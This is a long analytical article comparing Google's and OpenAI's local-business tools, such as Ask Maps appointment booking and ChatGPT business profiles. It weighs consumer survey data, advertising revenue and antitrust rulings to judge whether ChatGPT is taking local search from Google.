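In Google's example of a new Ask Maps feature, someone asks for a 4 p.m. nail appointment nearby and gets open slots at several businesses. If the feature is available on his phone, a man in Columbus, Ohio, who asks for a haircut at about 11 on Saturday morning should similarly see a few barbers with open times, perhaps 10:45 at one and 11:15 at another.

He picks 11:15. If the barber uses a booking company that connects fully with Google, he can probably confirm in a few taps. Otherwise he follows a link to the barber's booking page and books there. If the barber has no online calendar, Google can ring the shop. Reports differ on whether the call can make the booking. Holt's *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (2026) suggests that it can, while Newsroom America describes the calls as a way to find open appointments. If the call only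 finds a slot, he still has to book it before someone else does.

If he asks ChatGPT the same question, he may get a more useful description of the barbers. It might mention that one has good reviews for curly hair, and he could then ask which of the three is cheapest. He can open a barber's ChatGPT business profile, but he can't ask an agent there about Saturday, because OpenAI limits agents to online sellers and online service firms, as Sterling noted. He has to visit the barber's website or phone the shop, then do the same with the next barber if the first has no free slots.

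ChatGPT might still complete the booking by filling in the barber's online form, using a web-browsing agent like the one OpenAI introduced in July 2025. The agent could do this whether or not the barber has claimed a profile, so it isn't a reason for him to use Business Hub.

For this task Google's tools go further, at least in the United States. How well they work will depend on how many barbers in Columbus use a calendar that Google can read, and on whether the others answer the phone on a busy Friday. Customers also have to know that the feature exists. Near Media wrote that "almost nobody has heard of" the new Ask Maps features, though this is an impression, not a survey result. Customers who don't know about Ask Maps can still search for barbers as usual and press a booking button on a barber's profile.

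### Google's Business Agent and other tools for owners

Google launched Business Agent in January 2026, ten months before OpenAI had a product of the same name. Google's version lets shoppers chat with a retailer in Search. The first retailers included Lowe's, Michaels, Poshmark and Reebok, and eligible American retailers could turn it on in Merchant Center. It was only for retailers, so the barber in Columbus could not use it.

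Google is also rolling out an AI agent for messages sent through Google Business Profiles, which is closer to what he needs. Near Media reports that the agent answers customers' questions and passes the conversation to the business when it can't. A customer could ask whether he trims beards and get an answer while he is busy.

Blumenthal is concerned that Google, ChatGPT and other services may soon hand off unanswered questions to businesses, with no single inbox for them. For a barber who works alone, three inboxes could be worse than none, since customers will expect replies in all of them. Google also has a record of closing messaging products that businesses rely on. It ended an earlier chat feature in Google Business Profiles in July 2024.

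Google has also been making profiles easier to manage. In June it began adding a Business Profile connection to the Gemini app, according to Southern's *Google Is Adding Business Profile Tools To The Gemini App* (2026). On 6 November, Southern reported in *Google Gemini Business Profile Tools Are Coming To Workspace* (2026) that these tools would come to Workspace accounts, which many companies use for email and documents.

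The closest match to Business Hub is Google's Business Home. It brings together a company's Business Profile, Merchant Center, YouTube and advertising accounts, and Google was already rolling out a beta in October, according to SEOFOMO's *Your SEO & AI Search News and Updates* (2026). Business Hub's figures do include profile views, as Schwartz reported at the launch. Blumenthal's jeweller had five views in 28 days.

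### Paid places on Google

Google sells several kinds of local advertising alongside its free profiles. Local Services Ads promote businesses such as plumbers and lawyers at the top of the search results, and advertisers generally pay for each enquiry instead of each click. Other advertisers can pay for a marked place on Google Maps.

Google can use the free booking link on a business's profile in that business's paid ads. In 2025 it told Local Services advertisers that searchers could book from their ads through this link. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Local Service Ads Booking Links Now Charges Like Calls Automatically* (2025) reported that Google turned this on by default and charged for booking requests as it did for calls. A plumber who added a link for his existing customers could therefore have to pay for bookings made through his ads. In August 2026 Google expanded direct booking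 from these ads to more than 500 partners, according to Adegbola's *Google expands direct booking for Local Services Ads* (2026).

Google also puts ads in AI Mode, but it has so far earned less from conversations than from ordinary results pages. Google acknowledged that this had affected Search's performance even as people searched more, according to SEOFOMO's *SEO & AI Search News and Treats of the Week* (2026). It plans to expand AI Mode ads to more countries and to introduce "multi-turn" ads in the United States, which presumably continue over several questions and answers. OpenAI is attempting much the same thing with Sponsored Agents, which let a customer question the advertiser.

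### Whether Google was responding to OpenAI

Several of Google's changes came out close to OpenAI's launch, though most were probably not responses to it, given their dates.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Google | Google's Business Agent, for American retailers |
| 12 March | Google | Ask Maps, in the United States and India |
| 6 August | Google | Food ordering in Ask Maps |
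| October | Google | Business Home, and control over food-ordering links |
| 4–6 November | Google | Home-service booking in AI Mode, and restaurant booking in Japan |
| 10 November | OpenAI | Businesses in ChatGPT |
| 16 November | Google | Appointment search and calls in Ask Maps |
| 19 November | Google | Reports of hotel booking through AI Mode from ordinary results |
| 23 November | Google | Control over booking and reservation links |

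Google announced appointment search six days after OpenAI's launch, almost certainly too soon to have built it in response. It had been testing searches for beauty and wellness appointments in AI Mode since November 2025, and automated phone calls for much longer. Google could have moved the announcement forward, but the holidays are enough to explain the date, since it presented appointment search as one of several holiday features ten days before Thanksgiving.

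The control over booking links also has an ordinary explanation. Landsman wrote that restaurant owners had welcomed a similar control for food-delivery links, and that almost everyone then asked for the same for appointments and reservations. Companies don't always give their real reasons, but Google had released the food-delivery version before OpenAI's launch, which supports her account.

Google may have known what OpenAI was planning. Kaziukėnas had found an unfinished version of OpenAI's agents in July, and the search trade press was discussing a ChatGPT dashboard for websites by 8 November. An early release date therefore doesn't rule out that Google was responding to OpenAI. But there is no direct evidence that it was, and Google's Business Agent came out before any of those reports.

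Google probably wouldn't have put a chat assistant into Search so quickly if ChatGPT hadn't become popular, and AI Mode's booking features are part of that effort. But those features would very likely exist even if OpenAI had never let businesses claim profiles. Google also has a financial reason to develop them, since it needs AI Mode to earn more.

OpenAI may have built Business Hub partly in response to Google's efforts to stop other companies from scraping (automatically copying) its search results. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, a scraping company whose service OpenAI had reportedly used. On Near Media's podcast, Greg Sterling interpreted Business Hub partly as protection against such restrictions, because businesses that claim a profile give OpenAI their information directly.

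## Whether ChatGPT takes local searches and business from Google

ChatGPT and Google could compete for people's searches, business owners' time and advertisers' money. They compete for searches when someone who would have looked up a plumber on Google asks ChatGPT instead. They compete for time if an owner falls behind on her Google reviews because she is busy in Business Hub, and for money if a dry cleaner moves part of his Google budget to ChatGPT ads. Google could lose many searches without losing owners' time, for example if half of London asked ChatGPT where to get coffee but no café owner there used Business Hub.

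When Lacsina wrote that the launch put OpenAI in more direct competition with Google, he didn't say which of these he meant. ChatGPT's business profiles are a serious challenge to Google only if four claims are true: many people look for businesses through assistants, they do this instead of searching on Google, owners are willing to keep up a second profile, and Google can't offer the same thing. The evidence is good for the first claim but much weaker for the other three.

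### How many people ask an assistant

Three companies surveyed consumers about this in 2026. All three sell software for managing listings and reviews, so they gain if businesses worry about AI. Yext published reports on Britain (*2026 Consumer Search Behaviours*, 2026), the United States (*Consumer Search Behaviors Report*, 2026) and the world (*2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report*, 2026). *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026) gives BrightLocal's February results, and EMARKETER's *Google holds local search dominance as consumers compare sources before buying* summarises BrightLocal's July survey. Damian Rollison, who runs SOCi's research, described its latest survey in *EP 272* of Near Media's podcast.

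| Survey | Respondents | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yext, Britain | 600 consumers | Used AI for local search in the past month | 36.7% |
| Yext, worldwide | 3,848 people who search for local businesses | Used AI for local search in the past month | 42.7% |
| Yext, United States, March | 1,120 adults | Used AI for local search in the past month | 47% |
| Murphy for BrightLocal, United States, February | 1,002 adults | Use AI tools for local recommendations | 45% |
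| EMARKETER on BrightLocal, United States, July | 1,227 people who had recently searched for a local business | Use AI monthly for local recommendations | 31% |
| Near Media on SOCi, United States, September | 625 consumers | Used an AI tool to research a local business in the past 30 days | 52% |

The British figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 41%. Yext's numbers also vary slightly. *The Tipping Point is Already Here* (2026) gives 44% for the worldwide survey. Even so, between a third and a half of the people in these surveys now use AI to look for local businesses.

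Both figures have grown very fast from a year earlier, when SOCi's was 9% and BrightLocal's was 6%. Some of the rise in BrightLocal's survey may come from reaching a somewhat different group of people, because many other answers changed too. Use of Apple Maps for reviews nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%, use of local news sites fell from 48% to 29%, and the share of people who always read reviews rose from 29% to 41%. People don't usually change so many habits in one year. But a different group could hardly account for a rise from 6% to 45%, and SOCi found a similar jump among its own respondents.

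BrightLocal's figure fell from 45% in February to 31% in July, though nothing else suggests that AI use fell in between. The July question was about monthly use, and the February one probably counted anyone who had used AI this way over a longer period. EMARKETER compares the 31% with 6% a year earlier, and Murphy compares the 45% with the same 6%, so at least one of them is probably comparing answers to different questions.

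SOCi's 52% looks high. SOCi also found that 60% of consumers use AI tools at least monthly, so nearly nine in ten of those users would have researched a local business with AI in the past 30 days. *Start with Google, Alexa+ Local, SEO v. AEO, Local AI Varies* describes Near Media's own research, which found that 60% to 70% of AI users had ever done so. Applying that range to SOCi's 60% gives 36% to 42% of consumers, which is close to Yext's figures. SOCi had also cut its 1,000 responses to 625 to give equal weight to each age and income group. Because AI use rises with income, this could raise or lower the overall figure, although Rollison said it made little difference.

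None of these percentages is for ChatGPT alone. Yext found that ChatGPT was the most popular tool among AI users, but Google's Gemini came second, so Google gets some of the searches that these surveys count as AI. Rollison noted that Google now builds AI answers into ordinary search, which makes AI search and ordinary search hard to tell apart. A person who read an AI summary above Google's map could reasonably answer yes to SOCi's question.

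The surveys also count people rather than searches, so someone who asked ChatGPT for one electrician and looked up 20 other businesses on Google still counts as an AI user. When Yext asked where people start looking for a recommendation, AI came fifth, behind Google, review sites, map apps and social media. However, 54.5% of Americans with household incomes of $150,000 or more told Yext that they start with AI. The sample of 1,120 probably included no more than a few hundred people in that group.

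Mike Blumenthal pointed out on the podcast that people usually go back to a dentist or mechanic they already trust. They look for a new business mainly in an emergency, after moving to another city, or when they need someone they don't usually hire, such as a handyman. These searches are rare for any one person but valuable to the business that gets the job, so ChatGPT could matter to a plumber even if people seldom use it to find one.

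In a Yext survey, 28% of respondents worldwide and 24% in Britain said they had tried a new local business in the previous six months because of an AI recommendation. This may be the most useful measure for a business because it reflects customers rather than curiosity, although respondents may misremember what persuaded them. When British respondents ranked what had led them to a new business, friends and family came first, followed by social media, reviews and then Google search.

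### What people ask ChatGPT

OpenAI knows how many of ChatGPT's users ask about local businesses, but hasn't published the number. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and seeking information are the leading uses of ChatGPT on personal accounts, and that asking for information is the largest category outside work. A question about a local dentist would be counted together with questions on unrelated subjects, such as history.

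The share of messages seeking information on consumer ChatGPT accounts rose from 14% in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Software sorted the messages into 24 categories. The category for products to buy made up about 2% of messages, and there was no category for local businesses. A request for a nearby locksmith would probably have gone under "specific information", which also covers news, sports results and general knowledge.

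In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If one in 100 was about a local business, that would be 25 million a day. Google said in March 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. If one in ten of those was local, Google would get about 55 local searches for every local message sent to ChatGPT.

Both shares are guesses. BrightLocal's *Consumer Search Behavior* notes that no hard figure exists for how many Google searches are local, though marketers often give precise ones. ChatGPT has also grown by more than half since then, and one conversation can replace several searches. Even so, the local share of its messages would have to be far higher than 1% for ChatGPT to come close to Google in local searches.

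### Whether people ask ChatGPT instead of Google

In 2025, Semrush studied Google use among people who let a company record which websites they visit. Those who first used ChatGPT in early 2025 averaged 10.5 Google search sessions a week beforehand and 12.6 afterwards. This is evidence against ChatGPT simply replacing Google searches, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the increase. People may take up ChatGPT when they start a new job or course and have more to look up. Semrush also counted all searches, so local ones could have fallen while others rose.

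In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in the US government's case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in April, which he attributed to people using AI. Google responded the same day that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple's devices. Both statements could be true, because iPhone users can also search in Google's own app. Neither Cue nor Google mentioned local searches specifically.

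Google's totals are also of limited help because Google can count a question in AI Mode as a search, and follow-up questions there add to the total. Google could therefore report record numbers while fewer people type "plumber near me". All this evidence also dates from before the surveys showed a jump in AI use for local search. A similar panel study of local searches in 2026 would be much more informative.

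The best recent evidence is a July BrightLocal survey that asked Americans about the last time they looked for a local business. Google Search was the starting point for 52% and Google Maps for 9%, or 61% together. In an earlier BrightLocal survey, covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google & Apple Maps*, 45% named Google Search as their first choice and 15% named Google Maps, or 60% together. The two questions may not have been identical, but the results show no sign that ChatGPT has replaced Google as the starting point for many local searches.

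Many people go elsewhere after starting a local search on Google. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers are starting local searches on Google, then scattering*, only 19% went back to Google Search for further searches, and 75% used more than one channel, including social media (30%) and AI tools (23%). Overall, 71% used Google at some stage of the search, about the same share as the year before. Murphy also reports 71% for Google, but that is the share of people who use it for local business reviews, down from 83%. Google may therefore be losing some review readers while keeping its place in local search as a whole.

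SOCi found similar results. The share of people who use search engines at least monthly barely changed, from 83% to 84%, while AI use multiplied. Rollison concluded that people turn to AI "in addition to search". That is probably right for most people, but his figure doesn't measure how often they search. Someone who made ten local searches a month on Google last year and two this year would count as a monthly user in both years.

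Google's "steady" share in BrightLocal's survey rules out a collapse but not a slow decline. For a rough estimate, suppose 100 of every 1,000 people searching for local businesses start with an AI assistant. BrightLocal found that 43% of people who started with AI then checked details on Google, so 43 of the 100 would still use Google. If they had behaved like everyone else, 71 would have. Google would therefore lose 28 of about 710 users, or 4%, and its overall share would fall from 71% to about 68%. A survey of 1,227 people can't reliably detect a change that small.

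Restaurants may be more exposed than this average suggests. SOCi found that only 40% of people use a search engine to start looking for a restaurant, while the rest start with social media, AI, maps or review sites. But many people already started with social media or review sites before ChatGPT could search the web, and some of those who start with maps use Google Maps.

### Checking on Google afterwards

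Most people check an AI recommendation before acting on it. In SOCi's survey, 19% said they would contact the business directly, 33% would read reviews, 20% would look at social media, 16% would go to a search engine and 12% would consult several sources. BrightLocal found that 18% of AI users were comfortable contacting a business without further checks. In Yext's worldwide survey, only 5% went straight from an AI answer to a purchase.

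Yext and SOCi report different figures for how many people go to Google. In Yext's survey, 53% of respondents worldwide and 49% in Britain chose Google or Bing, while 16% of SOCi's respondents chose search engines. The figures probably differ mainly because Yext let people choose several steps, while SOCi appears to have recorded only one, since its answers add up to 100%. Many of the 33% who told SOCi they would read reviews would presumably read them on Google.

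People may also check less than they say they do. Rollison warned that survey answers can differ from behavior. Only 18% of respondents told SOCi that photos and videos matter when they choose a healthcare provider, but researchers who watched patients choose a doctor saw them scroll repeatedly in search of photos. Similarly, people who say they always read reviews may call the first plumber ChatGPT names when a pipe bursts.

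Near Media says customers usually get a shortlist from AI and then check it on Google. If that is right, ChatGPT makes a good Google Business Profile more valuable to a restaurant owner, because customers who have just heard of the restaurant will look at its photos, reviews and hours on Google. The two profiles would then complement each other more than they compete.

ChatGPT could reduce Google's advertising income from local businesses without reducing the number of Google searches. A person who starts on Google types "Italian restaurant near me" and sees several restaurants and perhaps some ads, but a person who has already chosen a restaurant in ChatGPT types its name and sees one profile. That search is worth less to advertisers because competitors have little chance of changing the customer's mind.

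ChatGPT hasn't visibly taken local searches or business from Google yet. Google's search business brought in about $225 billion in 2025, 13% more than the year before. ChatGPT makes $1 billion a year from ads, less than half a percent of that. These totals include every kind of advertiser, so a shift among plumbers and restaurants might not show up in them, but ChatGPT's ad revenue is too small for any such shift to have been large.

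Website visits are changing faster. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* (2026), which combined a survey of 2,650 Americans with traffic data from more than 100 brands and retailers, found that visits from AI platforms were growing by 176% a year. Conductor, a marketing software company, estimated that AI tools supplied about 1% of website visits in 2025. A year of growth at L.E.K.'s rate would bring that to about 3%.

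L.E.K. also found that AI users now start researching purchases on AI platforms more often than on search engines. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people are asking an assistant instead of Google, though it covers only people who already use AI. It also concerns shopping more than local discovery, where the customer may never visit a website.

In a mid-2025 Gartner survey of 377 American consumers, about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new. Of the same respondents, 31% said AI summaries made their research longer and 16% said they made it shorter. If AI leads people to research more, Google and OpenAI can both gain searches. The survey was small, and opinions of chatbots have probably improved since.

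### Whether owners will keep a second profile

The case for claiming a ChatGPT business profile is that it costs little. Neely argues that a bad description from an assistant can cost a business far more, through losses that never appear in its figures. Sterling called the claiming process "fairly simple but not friction-free".

If a plumber spends half an hour setting up the profile and ten minutes a month on it after that, he will have spent two and a half hours in the first year. At $50 an hour, that costs him $125, which one extra job would probably cover. A café that makes $3 on each coffee and pastry would need 42 extra customers to cover the same amount, and its owner would have a hard time telling from Business Hub whether she got them.

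Murphy cites other BrightLocal research that only 35% of small businesses have a Google Business Profile, although Google has offered free listings for about two decades and far more people use it than ChatGPT for local searches. The figure may leave out listings that Google created and nobody claimed. Still, if most small businesses don't use Google's profiles, OpenAI shouldn't expect most of them to use its own, especially when many local businesses can't add a missing listing.

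OpenAI may not need most businesses to sign up. The owners of the third that already manage a Google profile care most about being found online, and they know how the process works. Some of them will claim a ChatGPT profile in the first few months to stop anyone else from claiming it. ChatGPT profiles could also attract owners without a Google profile, particularly online sellers, whom Google mostly excludes.

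Businesses that claim ChatGPT profiles could easily neglect them, as the companies in SOCi's index largely did with their Yelp reviews. If an owner changes her hours and updates Google but not ChatGPT, her old hours would remain in a verified profile with a blue check mark, which might make them more convincing than if she had never claimed the profile.

Another obstacle is that only 40% of local businesses have a dedicated website, according to Murphy. A barber without one can use his Google profile as a substitute, but ChatGPT has much less information about him. Creating a website would probably help him more than claiming a ChatGPT profile, but it would take much more time.

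Even if owners keep up both profiles, Google loses very little, because entering the same details in ChatGPT doesn't make the Google profile less useful. Owners have long been able to manage listings on Yelp, Facebook, Apple Maps and Bing, and Microsoft lets them copy their Google details into Bing. Larger companies pay firms such as Yext to update all their listings from one place.

EMARKETER advises businesses to treat the Google profile as the authoritative record and check that ChatGPT and other services match it. An owner who follows this advice still puts Google first and maintains ChatGPT as one more copy. The two companies would compete for her time mainly if both expected her to answer customers' messages, because replies need attention every day and can't be copied from one service to the other.

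### Whether Google can match ChatGPT

Google has most of what a rival local service would need, including its own map, billions of users, and profiles that owners have been correcting for years. It also keeps getting new reviews. In Murphy's survey, 45% of American consumers had written a Google review in the past year, compared with 34% for Facebook and 24% for Yelp. ChatGPT mostly relies on reviews that people wrote for other sites, and OpenAI would need years to collect as many of its own.

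Google has also copied ChatGPT's conversational format in AI Mode and Ask Maps. People also see AI on Google without looking for these features. Bain found in September 2025 that 46% of 1,500 consumers used the AI overviews that search engines put above their results. Someone who gets a good enough answer from an overview has less reason to open ChatGPT.

Default placement helps Google as well. On the podcast, Sterling said that some of his survey samples happened to include many Android users, who strongly preferred Google's services, particularly Gemini. Blumenthal attributed this to Google's products being bundled with the phone. ChatGPT's users had to install it or go to its website, which took more effort but may also mean they like it more.

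ChatGPT's advantage is its existing audience, since people who use it for other reasons could also ask it about businesses. A couple might use ChatGPT to plan the budget, guest count and menu for their wedding. When they need a caterer, it is easier to ask in the same conversation than to explain everything again on Google. Google can build a similar feature, but it can't easily get people to do their planning in Gemini.

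Google also has more to lose by changing, because answering "Italian restaurant near me" with one well-chosen recommendation gives up ad space that OpenAI never had. This gives Google a reason to hold back, though its releases this autumn suggest that it isn't doing so much. Google has matched most of what ChatGPT does in local search, but it can't copy people's habit of opening ChatGPT. OpenAI has further to go to match Google's map and reviews.

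### What the competition cases change

Courts and regulators could limit Google's advantages. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. In his September 2025 remedies decision, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. But he banned exclusive deals for Search, Chrome and Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. In December 2025 he limited default deals to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February.

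The ban on exclusive deals helps ChatGPT a little. A phone maker can take Google's money for default search and still preinstall ChatGPT. Most people will probably keep using the default search engine, and Google can still pay for that position. A company can switch its default every year, but it would give up a large payment from Google, and OpenAI would have to offer something comparable.

The shared data could matter more. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results the year before and been refused. He also said OpenAI was years away from being able to answer 80% of queries with its own search technology. Google's data could help ChatGPT find more plumbers' websites and rank them better. But it wouldn't give OpenAI the relationship Google has with the owners who update their profiles or the customers who write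 reviews.

In Europe, the Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings. In March 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Google breaks this rule by treating its own shopping, hotel, transport and other services better than competing ones in search results. Google had already removed some links between Search and Google Maps in Europe to comply with the law, so users there may have to open Maps separately to get directions to a restaurant.

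Restrictions like these make it harder for Google to promote its own local services on its search page. They would directly benefit mostly booking and comparison sites, which want a better place in Google's results. ChatGPT would benefit only if people found Google less convenient as a result and used ChatGPT instead.

In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must share search data with rivals, including whether AI chatbots can qualify. It planned to finish within six months. The data covers what people search for, which results they see and which ones they click. OpenAI could use it to learn which plumbers people in Lyon click on in search results, but not what customers thought of the work.
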